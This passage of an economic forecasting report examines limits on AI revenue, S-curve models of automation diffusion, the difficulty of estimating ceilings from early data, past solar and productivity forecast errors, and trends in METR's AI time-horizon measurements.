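The slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing to find better algorithms. But chips will probably keep improving, and a higher share of revenue could go to computing for a while.

Investment can fall long before revenue reaches any ceiling, because companies order data centres years ahead. Anthropic's commitments from late 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, well above its current revenue run rate. Some of its contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that revenue of $251 billion in 2031, about three times today's run rate, would still halve Anthropic's valuation, and they expect such a fall to spread to other AI companies. New investment would then become harder to finance. In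 the BIS model described earlier, firms similarly stop innovating when they expect too few sales.

Borrowing makes the investment more vulnerable to disappointing revenue. The BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (2026) describes the boom as increasingly financed by debt, and according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026. However, Epoch AI concludes in a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on computing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that.

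The data centres already built would also remain after a collapse in investment. Their owners would probably cut prices, and cheaper computing could help existing models spread even while the development of new ones slowed.

### Whether new markets make the wage bill irrelevant

Some forecasters think current wages are the wrong starting point, because customers will use AI for work that nobody does today. For instance, a small shop might never pay a lawyer to read every supplier contract, but would pay a few dollars for a model to do it.

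The price of such work is limited, though, because if the shop had valued the review at more than the lawyer's fee, it would already have hired a lawyer. New uses therefore raise revenue above the old wages only when the price elasticity of demand is above one, as it once was for cloth, or when AI does things that no number of people could do, such as checking every payment at a large bank within a fraction of a second.

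You and Bye raise the stronger possibility that each improvement in capability opens another market with its own S-curve. Chatbots led to one burst of revenue and coding agents to another. Models that can manage large projects or do most office work might bring a third. By this argument, slower growth in late 2026 could be a pause between two curves.

If AI raises output several times over, today's world GDP of $120 trillion will not limit revenue for long. Anthropic's plans depend partly on growth of this kind. Mowshowitz reads the company's core strategy as using AI to improve AI, which, if it worked, could lower costs and bring new markets sooner.

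Revenue from final customers can't exceed what those customers have to spend. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* points out that in the scenarios with the largest AI markets, many people also lose highly paid jobs. Other firms and the owners of capital would have to do more of the buying, and governments might respond with new taxes or rules that protect jobs. Anyone forecasting $30 trillion in AI revenue by the early 2030s therefore needs to explain who would pay and how much the rest of the economy would have grown by then. That revenue would be a quarter of world GDP at today's level, or about 8 percent if GDP tripled.

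## Curves for the spread of automation across tasks and firms

How much work machines do in a given year depends on both the ceiling and how fast automation approaches it. Forecasters usually describe this approach with an S-shaped curve, and each common curve implies a different reason why automation spreads. Two forecasts with the same starting point, ceiling and value for 2030 can still differ by almost half for 2033 because they use different curves.

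### Four curves with a ceiling

In these formulas, x is the share of the ceiling reached by time t, r sets the speed and B sets the starting level. The letters p, q and β are explained below.

| Curve | Speed of growth | Level at time t | Level at which growth is fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | r·x·(1 − x) | 1/(1 + B·e^(−rt)) | 50% of the ceiling |
| Gompertz | r·x·ln(1/x) | e^(−B·e^(−rt)) | 37% |
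| Bass | (p + q·x)·(1 − x) | (1 − e^(−(p+q)t))/(1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t)) | (1 − p/q)/2, always below 50% |
| Richards | r·x·(1 − x^β) | (1 + B·e^(−βrt))^(−1/β) | (1 + β)^(−1/β) |

The logistic curve describes spread by contact. Firms that use a machine meet firms that don't, and some of the firms without it then adopt it. These meetings are most frequent when half of firms use the machine, so adoption grows fastest then, and it takes as long to rise from 10 to 50 percent as from 50 to 90. The curve suits automation that managers adopt after seeing it work at a competitor. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few formal models of how AI spreads, but cites one of this epidemic type that Dahlke and colleagues applied to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

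On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Yearly gains peak early and then tail off slowly, so the rise from 50 to 90 percent takes 57 percent longer than the rise from 10 to 50. That fits a bank that automates its standard forms first and then deals with old computer systems and unusual cases. The curve is less suitable for the very beginning, because its growth rate has no upper limit at low levels, as *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* notes in a study that includes models of tumour growth. A forecaster also can't take r from a logistic curve and use it in a Gompertz one. With r at 0.5 and x at 10 percent, the logistic quantity grows at 45 percent a year and the Gompertz quantity at 115 percent.

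In 1969, Frank Bass added outside influence to models of adoption by imitation. In the Bass model, p measures how readily people adopt a product without being influenced by existing users, for example because of advertising, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. If p is zero, the curve is logistic. The model suits AI features that a software company switches on for all its customers at once, because adoption doesn't depend on customers imitating each other.

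*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) uses the Bass model and sets p at 0.002 for every level of vehicle automation. If q were 0.4 a year (an illustrative value), new adoption would peak after about 13 years. Raising p to 0.02 would bring the peak forward to about 7 years, but cumulative adoption at the peak would fall only slightly, from 49.8 to 47.5 percent of the ceiling.

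*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the extensions of this model, two of which matter for ceilings. One multiplies the speed of adoption by a factor that depends on price changes, so a price cut brings adoption forward without raising the ceiling. This assumption is questionable for AI, because cheaper computing also makes new tasks worth automating. The other extension lets adopters stop using the technology. With p at 0.002, q at 0.4 and a tenth of users quitting each year, use levels off at about 75 percent of the market, even though everyone in it is a potential user. If firms try AI and drop it, adoption could similarly level off well below the nominal ceiling.

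The Richards curve has an extra parameter, β, that moves the point of fastest growth. At β = 1 it is the logistic curve, and as β approaches zero it becomes the Gompertz curve. Growth is fastest at 58 percent of the ceiling when β = 2 and at 67 percent when β = 4. A high β suits automation that spreads almost exponentially until little suitable work remains, as might happen if AI agents can install and configure themselves. But the forecaster has to choose β, usually with little evidence.

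### The three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues combine the two logistic curves and the straight-line log gain described earlier in their scenarios. Multiplying the affected share by the diffusion share gives the fraction of the economy's work that AI performs.

| | Mid-2026 | Ceiling | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 14% | 62.4% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
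| Diffusion share | 10% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done by AI | 1.4% | 62.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log gain | 0.30 to 0.45 | none | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP compared with no AI | | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The values are for the start of 2030, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by much more than the 13 percent gain in TFP, mainly because firms add machines and computers until the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been.

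The 14 percent comes from a measure of which tasks people use Claude for at work. The measure counts assistance as half and tasks for which Claude is rarely used as zero, and its data are from late 2025, so the figure is probably low. The 10 percent is more of a judgment. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because most of those firms use AI for only a few tasks.

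Errors in these starting values matter far less than errors in the 2030 values, which are assumptions. If the true diffusion share in mid-2026 was 15 percent and the extreme scenario still reaches 60 percent in 2030, the same curve gives 93 percent in mid-2033 instead of 95. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

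In a survey of American adults, the median respondent's answers imply that AI will affect 44 percent of tasks by 2030, with a diffusion share of 40 percent and a log gain of 0.44. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on each person's answers, and the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

### How two points and a ceiling determine the slope

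On a logistic curve, the ratio of the level reached to the room still left grows exponentially. If a quantity has reached y and its ceiling is K, this ratio is y/(K − y). The slope κ, which is the curve's initial growth rate, therefore follows from the ratio at two dates:

κ = ln(later ratio / earlier ratio) / years between them

For the affected share in the extreme scenario:

1. In mid-2026 the ratio is 0.14/(0.624 − 0.14) = 0.289.
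2. At the start of 2030 it is 0.50/(0.624 − 0.50) = 4.03.
3. The ratio grows 13.9-fold in three and a half years, so κ = ln(13.9)/3.5 = 0.75.

The same calculation gives slopes of 0.14 in the modest scenario and 0.33 in the substantial one. For the diffusion share, the slopes are 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74.

These slopes also determine when each share grows fastest, which is when it reaches half its ceiling. In the extreme scenario, the affected share reaches that point in early 2028 and the diffusion share in mid-2029, so the spread of AI is already slowing by 2030. Both shares reach it during 2030 in the substantial scenario and around 2035 or 2036 in the modest scenario.

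The ceiling also affects the slope. If all tasks were within reach, the ratio would rise only from 0.16 to 1, and κ would be 0.52. The higher ceiling lowers the initial growth rate because both curves have to pass through the same two points.

### Continuing the extreme scenario past 2030

The table below continues the extreme scenario with the same slopes and ceilings, and the log gain keeps rising by 0.10 a year. The TFP gains come from the exact CES formula at σ = 0.5, with wages and the price of capital held fixed.

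| Date | Affected share | Diffusion share | Work done by AI | Log gain | TFP gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.45 | 0.3% |
| Start of 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 13% |
| Mid-2033 | 61% | 95% | 58% | 1.15 | 39% |
| 2040 | 62% | 100% | 62% | 1.80 | 65% |
| 2060 | 62% | 100% | 62% | 3.80 | 115% |

AI's share of work grows 21-fold between mid-2026 and 2030, reaching 30 percent. That is nearly half of the ceiling, so the share can then only about double. Another 21-fold rise is impossible because it would put the share at 643 percent by mid-2033.

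The productivity boom fades as the spread of AI slows. AI adds about 6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the early 2030s, 2.6 points in the later 2030s and 1.3 points after 2040. The remaining growth comes almost entirely from the log gain. If the log gain never stopped rising, the TFP gain would approach 156 percent. If it levelled off at 1.6, the figure Anthropic estimated from Claude conversations, the TFP gain would end at 59 percent. If it stayed at its 2030 value, the TFP gain would end at 30 percent. A forecast to 2060 therefore depends heavily on whether the time needed for each task keeps falling, and the scenarios provide no evidence on this beyond 2030.

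The next table shows how the share of work done by AI in mid-2033 depends on the choice of curve. Each curve passes through the same values in mid-2026 and 2030, and all except the exponential have the same ceilings.

| Curve | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 9% | 30% | 54% |
| Bass, with p a tenth of q | 9% | 33% | 56% |
| Logistic | 10% | 37% | 58% |
| Richards, with β = 2 | 11% | 44% | 61% |
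| Exponential | 11% | 103% | 643% |

In the modest scenario, AI is so far from its ceiling that even the exponential is acceptable. In the extreme scenario, AI is so close to its ceiling that all four S-curves give similar answers. The shape matters most in between, where the Richards curve gives almost 50% more than the Gompertz curve. A forecaster working with something like the substantial scenario therefore has good reason to try more than one curve, while one working with the extreme scenario would do better to focus on estimating the ceiling.

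### Natural maxima and the tasks they leave out

Korinek and colleagues use two ceilings, all cognitive work and every instance of a task, which they call natural maxima. Using these means they don't have to estimate a ceiling from early data. But a natural maximum depends on which technologies the forecaster includes, and the 62.4 percent figure leaves out robots.

If machines could eventually do every task that people do now, and the affected share still rose from 14 percent to 50 percent by 2030, the forecast for 2030 would be the same. But by mid-2033, AI and robots would do 82 percent of the work instead of 58 percent. The limit on the TFP gain would rise even more, from 2.6 times the starting level to 6.25 times.

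Raising the ceiling of a single curve is a crude way to add robots, though, because it assumes that physical work is automated on the same timetable as office work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) gives each its own curve. Machines start out doing half of the tasks in both routine and cognitive work. Robots begin to spread first and eventually do about 95 percent of routine tasks. AI starts later but spreads twice as fast, and eventually does about 99 percent of cognitive tasks. Wossnig treats near-complete automation as a long-run scenario and doesn't claim that current data show it happening.

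Adding a separate robot curve to the extreme scenario changes the later years much more than the earlier ones. Suppose robots do 1 percent of physical work at the start of 2030 and then spread as fast as the affected share does in that scenario. In mid-2033 they add only 5 percentage points to the share of today's work done by machines. By 2040 they add 36 points, raising that share from 62 percent to 98 percent. A forecaster checking the model against data in 2033 might conclude that the ceiling of 62.4 percent was about right, even though the share would soon pass it.

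The same ceiling may also be too high for AI without robots. It counts all the work in the occupations it covers as cognitive, including that of registered nurses, doctors and teachers. Anthropic's own example of a task that AI cannot do is bathing a patient, which is part of a nurse's job. Kording and Marinescu put a teacher in a classroom in the physical sector. Korinek and colleagues assume, when converting their survey answers, that at least 5 percent of knowledge work will still be done in person, but the ceiling in the scenarios does not subtract any in-person work.

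A diffusion share of 100 percent is equally optimistic, since some customers will insist on a person and some firms will give up on AI. If diffusion levelled off at 80 percent, AI's share of work in the extreme scenario would end at 50 percent instead of 62 percent.

### Schedules imposed from outside

In all these models, the forecaster sets the speed of automation in advance, which makes it possible to change one assumption at a time. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) does this with a logistic curve to examine the harm caused by speed alone. Machines eventually take over 35 percent of labour tasks in every version, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent of that total takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years.

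Automation displaces at most 2.6 percent of the workforce in a year on the slow schedule and 8.75 percent on the fast one. Retraining programmes can take only so many people at once, so queues form, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. For the faster transition to be worth its cost, automation has to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent in total.

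The ceiling is an assumption here too, and it strongly affects the result. The required productivity gain is 3.8 percent if machines eventually take over 25 percent of tasks, and 9.9 percent if they take over 45 percent. A ceiling that is too low would therefore understate the cost of rapid automation, because it would undercount the people who need retraining.

A fixed schedule also leaves out how firms respond to wages. In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers push down wages in the jobs they move to, but employers keep automating at the scheduled rate.

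### Firms that automate when it pays

A model can instead let each firm compare costs. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the saving on an automated task is the wage minus the cost of AI. As firms automate more, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall, which reduces the saving and discourages further automation.

A model of this kind can produce a logistic curve even if no firm ever copies another. Suppose tasks differ in how cheap AI has to become before it costs less than a worker, and the logarithms of these break-even costs follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. As AI gets cheaper at a steady rate, it passes the break-even point of a few easy tasks, then of many ordinary ones, and finally of a few difficult ones. The share of tasks automated follows a logistic curve whose slope is

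κ = rate at which AI's cost falls / spread of the break-even costs

The imitation and cost explanations fit the same data up to 2030, but their forecasts would differ if AI stopped getting cheaper that year. A curve based on imitation would still rise from 60 to 95 percent by mid-2033, while a curve based on costs would stay at 60 percent because every firm that could gain from automating would already have done so.

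Wages matter in the same way. Suppose AI's cost halves every year and the diffusion share in the extreme scenario would reach 60 percent in 2030 if wages didn't respond. In that scenario the wage for cognitive work ends up 11.5 percent below its path without AI. A fall of that size would reduce the diffusion share to about 57 percent. Korinek and colleagues also run a version in which wages adjust immediately and fall by 42 percent, which would reduce it to about 45 percent. (Both figures depend on the assumed rate of cost decline. If AI gets cheaper more slowly, a given fall in wages has a larger effect.)

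Korinek and colleagues include a cost test, but it doesn't determine the schedule. A firm keeps a task automated unless the rental price of capital has risen relative to the wage by more than the log gain. In the extreme scenario that relative price rises by about 0.27 in logs, well below the log gain of 0.80, so the imposed schedule is consistent with what firms would choose. In the version with flexible wages it rises by about 0.69, assuming the price of capital increases as much as in the main version. That removes most of the saving, so a firm with slightly worse results from AI than average would do better to hire people again.

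Evidence from solar panels suggests that modelling the decision can improve forecasts, but only if the model describes it well. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared five models on quarters that they had not been fitted to:

| Model | Average error in number of adopters |
|---|---|
| Households compare buying now with waiting | 15.6% |
| Statistical model of when each household adopts | 21.8% |
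| Households look only partly ahead | 26.4% |
| Households consider only whether buying pays today | 43.4% |
| Bass curve fitted to total adoption | 47.2% |

The Bass curve did worst because adoption was still at an early stage and the data did not yet form an S-curve. A simple cost comparison did almost as badly, apparently because it left out the option of waiting for a better deal. A statistical model with no theory of the decision to adopt did better than both.

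Firms considering AI face a similar choice. Reorganising an office around this year's AI model may be profitable, but waiting a year might make the reorganisation cheaper and avoid doing it twice. A cost model that ignores waiting would then predict adoption too early. Its predictions become more accurate if a competitor's head start is hard to recover from, because firms then have less reason to wait.

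The right approach depends on the question. An imposed schedule is enough to study how an economy would cope with a given amount of automation. It can't show how a tax on computing, a fall in wages or an end to price cuts would change that amount, because adoption in such a model doesn't depend on any of them.

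## Estimating a ceiling before it has been reached

Every S-curve needs a ceiling, but some quantities, such as annual robot sales or spending on computing, have no natural maximum. For these, forecasters often estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to past data, which works well only after growth has clearly slowed. Before that, the estimate depends mostly on noise and on the choice of curve, and forecasters have set ceilings both far too high and far too low.

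### Two ceilings that fit the same data

The table shows two logistic curves whose ceilings differ tenfold. Both start at 1 and reach 10 after six years. The last column is an exponential through the same two points.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
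| 10 | 36 | 45 | 47 |
| 15 | 80 | 245 | 318 |
| 20 | 97 | 691 | 2,168 |

Up to year six, no two columns differ by more than 3 percent. The curve with the lower ceiling initially grows at 40 percent a year and the other at 39 percent. A forecaster has to estimate both the growth rate and the ceiling, so a small error in the growth rate can hide a very large error in the ceiling.

Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and each yearly figure has a random error of about 5 percent. After six years, a standard 95 percent range for the ceiling runs from just under 30 to infinity. The data would rule out unlimited growth only if the errors were about 1 percent or smaller. A forecaster who began with even odds on ceilings of 100 and 1,000 would typically end up at about 52 to 48. By year 11, when the quantity has reached 45 percent of its ceiling, the range narrows to roughly 70 to 140. That is narrow enough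 to be useful, but by then absolute growth is close to its peak.

### Tests of fitted ceilings

Studies with real and simulated data find the same problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examine studies that fit the Bass model without knowing the size of the market. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data. The estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as later years are added, and also as the estimated ceiling rises. A higher estimate of one can offset a lower estimate of the other, because a small market with strong imitation can look much like a large market with weak imitation.

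In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the noise and the length of the historical period. Their look-up tables give the uncertainty in the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. Their rule of thumb assumes that each data point is accurate to better than 10 percent and that the data cover at least half of the curve, but many forecasts of new technologies start with data that cover far less of it.

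Standard methods also underestimate the ceiling on average, even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve, according to Wagenvoort's *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). This is probably because a few weak years at the end of a series look like the start of a plateau. To correct for this, Wagenvoort simulates many series with the estimated growth rate and amount of noise, which standard methods estimate with little bias. The average error in the ceilings fitted to these series shows how far to adjust the original estimate. For solar panels and electric cars, the corrected estimates point to continued growth.

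The choice of curve is another source of error. Wagenvoort also compiled 120 histories of technologies spreading and found that the typical S-curve is asymmetric. A relative of the Richards curve best predicted data left out of the fit, and it explained nearly 95 percent of the variation across technologies. Forecasters sometimes estimate the ceiling by waiting for growth to peak and doubling the level reached, which is correct for a symmetric logistic curve. But a Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37 percent of its ceiling, so doubling gives an estimate 26 percent too low.

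### Solar forecasts that levelled off too soon

Solar power is a well-documented case of forecasters expecting a plateau too early. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that level by 2016, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. At the start of 2026 it had more than 3,000 GW, according to PVTIME's *612GW! SolarPower Europe forecasts new global PV additions for 2026*.

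The IEA repeated the error for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the agency kept raising its starting point to match actual solar installations, but each time projected that annual installations would stay about the same. Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy, said in Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* that this assumption had been wrong for 20 years.

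The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made similar mistakes when forecasting solar's share of American electricity, as did the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, when forecasting annual installations. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 in pv magazine.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
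|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2000 | 0.02% of US electricity by 2020 | 1.3% in 2016 |
| EIA, 2010 | 0.03% of US electricity by 2035 | 1.3% in 2016 |
| IEA, 2010 | 294 GW in total by 2030 | over 3,000 GW at the start of 2026 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | at most 125 GW a year through 2024 | about 595 GW in 2024 |
| IEA's net-zero scenario, 2022 | annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 664 GW in 2025 |

The last row is the most striking because that scenario had more solar power than any other in the outlooks. Lopez and colleagues also found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the agency's problem was specific to fast-growing technologies.

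In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, the IEA gave its reasons for expecting a plateau in annual solar installations. They had grown by 27 percent a year and reached 97 GW in 2017. At that rate they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power plants built in 2015. The policy goals of the largest markets required only about 70 GW a year. Falling costs didn't guarantee growth, since annual installations of onshore wind had dropped from 65 to 44 GW in two years while wind power got cheaper.

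But the exponential that the IEA doubted gives 656 GW for 2025, almost exactly the actual figure, although it was much too high for 2020, at about 200 GW compared with an actual 135. Policy goals were a poor ceiling because governments raise them as a technology gets cheaper. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and in 2016 it set the target for the same year at 105 GW. The EIA likewise assumed that existing policies would not change, so its forecasts dropped tax credits when they were due to expire.

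Extrapolating growth has also produced errors. The EIA's 1990 outlook forecast that solar would supply nearly 0.7 percent of American electricity by 2010, ten times the actual share. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended the three-decade average growth rate of 42.5 percent a year and calculated that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027, though it described this as only an extrapolation. In 2025 solar supplied about 9 percent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy, so the 2027 figure is out of reach. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumed that cumulative production would grow 32 percent a year up to 2025, which it acknowledged was high compared with most of the literature. Total capacity then tripled in the four years to the start of 2026, which is the same annual rate of growth.

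Growth in annual solar installations may be slowing. The growth rate fell from 85 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) forecasts that installations will fall in 2026 and grow again in 2027. A logistic curve fitted to the annual figures for 2022 to 2025 gives a ceiling of about 700 GW a year, only 5 percent above the latest figure. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe this pattern of estimated ceilings falling just above the latest figure, so the estimate is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Lopez and colleagues expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year before 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW in the 2030s.

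### Productivity growth that fell short of an exponential

Forecasters have commonly expected too much growth in national productivity. Most growth models assume that TFP rises by a constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this with a model in which TFP rises by a constant amount each year. (Jones here is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) Philippon had argued for the second model in an earlier paper.

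If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5 percent at first, but only 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line and an exponential to data from 1947 to 1983. The straight line predicts TFP up to 2019 well, while the exponential is much too high. The falling growth rate doesn't imply a ceiling, since constant increments eventually carry TFP past any level.

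The main test uses US data from 1890 to 2022. For each year, Jones and colleagues forecast TFP ten years ahead using only the data available at the time, and score each model by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. They initially give the exponential model a 90 percent probability. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1970, but after that the probability shifts almost entirely to the additive model. The additive model also does better in most of the 23 countries they test, where the exponential model's ten-year errors are 30 to 60 percent larger. Taiwan's TFP followed a nearly straight line even during its economic "miracle". The evidence for China is ambiguous, and Ireland is an exception.

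*Report likelihood ratios*, a blog post about Philippon's earlier paper, raises two objections:

- US data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. But year-to-year swings in TFP growth have become smaller since then, which a linear model captures automatically. If both models allow for this, the ratio drops to 1.56, which would only raise even odds to 61 percent.
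- British data going back to the thirteenth century favour the exponential model, if both models can change their growth rates at the same dates.

The 2026 paper partly answers the first objection. The additive model still does better when Jones and colleagues compare only the size of forecast errors, a test that ignores how much uncertainty each model predicts. They also accept that a gently curving path might fit as well as a straight line. The second objection is harder to judge, because the British figures are rough estimates based on GDP per head and the blogger doubts that the computer found the best fit.

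For a forecast of TFP to 2060, using an outdated growth rate is a much bigger error than using the wrong curve. If the postwar linear trend continues, TFP will rise by 29 percent between 2026 and 2060. An exponential that starts from the trend's current growth rate gives 33 percent, while one that keeps the 1947 rate of 2.5 percent gives 132 percent.

Neither model predicted the acceleration of the 1930s, and both forecast far too little growth for the 1950s. The annual increment more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950 as several new technologies spread. If automation causes another such break, a straight line through past data will again be too low. The additive model is a good baseline for an economy without a break, but it can't predict one.

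### S-curves fitted to AI capability

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 to METR's time horizons (the task lengths that AI systems complete with 50 percent success) can now be tested against later measurements. The curve's midpoint is in June 2025, when a logistic curve would be halfway to its ceiling. Two months later GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Even the bottom of that range is nearly twice the implied ceiling.

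The S-curve had fitted the earlier data very closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair because METR fitted its curve to logarithms. Despite the S-curve's close fit, its ceiling was several times too low.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which separates a system's basic ability from its ability to reason step by step:

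time horizon = constant × basic ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, with an estimated midpoint of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless another breakthrough arrives. The result for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't contradict this forecast. METR's series ends in May 2026, shortly before the two forecasts separate. AI systems have kept improving since then, but the series can't show whether time horizons have grown more slowly.

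Some evidence points against a general slowdown before that date. In the simplest version of the theory, the growth rate falls each time one component levels off, so time horizons should take longer and longer to double. METR instead found that the doubling time shortened, from about seven months over the period since 2019 to 131 days over the period since 2023. A new component such as reasoning can explain a temporary acceleration, but then a forecast of a plateau depends on no other such component appearing. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle this question.

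Forecasts without a ceiling can rest on equally thin evidence. Also in February 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fitted an exponential to METR's data and extended it to the end of 2030. The fit uses the 80 percent success threshold and only the 10 of 32 systems with "gpt" in their names. Two papers published that month therefore used the same source, one to project a plateau and the other to project several more years of exponential growth. METR doesn't rely on S-curves because, when a series covers only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

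Time horizons are also measured on an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It lets the difficulty of a task vary flexibly with its length, instead of assuming that each doubling in length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily above that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in time horizons could partly reflect systems passing through the easier range, and slower growth afterwards wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had slowed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

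### When a test reaches its limit

Most tests of AI report a percentage of correct answers, which cannot exceed 100, so scores on a fixed test must eventually flatten even if the systems keep improving at a constant rate. Suppose each new system multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. Starting from 50 percent, successive systems score 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent, and the gains shrink from 23 points to 3.

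Broken tasks can make a test level off even earlier. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives the example of a test on which broken tasks keep every system from scoring more than 98 percent. Measured on that test, the length of task that a system completes with 99 percent success would be zero for every system.

Time horizons have no built-in maximum, but the available tasks limit what researchers can measure. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. As systems approach the end of the scale, such details of the analysis can add or remove a bend in the trend. Forecasters can check for a real limit by giving the same systems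 harder or longer tasks. If scores level off only on the old test, that ceiling doesn't belong in a model of automation.

Even a real limit on time horizons wouldn't directly imply a limit on automation. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software. An economic forecast depends on how many tasks AI can do at an acceptable cost and error rate, and that number could keep rising after time horizons stopped growing.

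### Putting a distribution on the ceiling

When data cover only the start of a curve, most of the information about its ceiling must come from other sources. Some limits follow from definitions or physics. Machines can't do more than 100 percent of tasks, and solar panels can't collect more energy than the sunlight that reaches them. Other limits depend on conditions at a particular date, such as the IEA's policy goals or the 23 percent of computer vision tasks for which automation would have paid for itself at the costs of the time. Limits of this second kind are reasonable for a forecast over a few years, but a forecaster should expect them to change over several decades.

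Forecasters can then assign probabilities to a range of ceilings instead of choosing one. Wagenvoort does this for energy, using the 120 histories to judge which curves are plausible. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range from 13,000 to 470,000. The world produced 2,778 terawatt-hours of solar power in 2025. For wind, the median is about 5,000 and the range is much narrower, from 4,000 to 17,000.

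The range for solar is wide because the data barely constrain it, but physical and economic limits could narrow it. Wagenvoort compares the median with all the useful energy the world consumes today, so the top of the range would require the world to use almost six times as much. This is possible, particularly if automation greatly increases output, but a forecaster who considers it unlikely should assign less probability to the top of the range.

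Ranges like these also need testing. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) tested its method for forecasting costs on more than 50 technologies by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what happened later. If a method's 90 percent ranges contain the outcome only half the time, they are far too narrow.

The same approach works for automation. The table applies the exact CES formula to four possible ceilings on the affected share. It assumes that people use AI on all the affected work, with a log gain of 1.6, that labour makes up 60 percent of costs, and that σ is 0.5. The probabilities are only illustrative.

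| Ceiling on the affected share | What machines can do | Probability | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | cognitive work, except the part done in person | 20% | 43% |
| 62.4% | all work in cognitive occupations | 40% | 59% |
| 80% | the same, plus about half of other work | 25% | 85% |
| 100% | everything | 15% | 123% |
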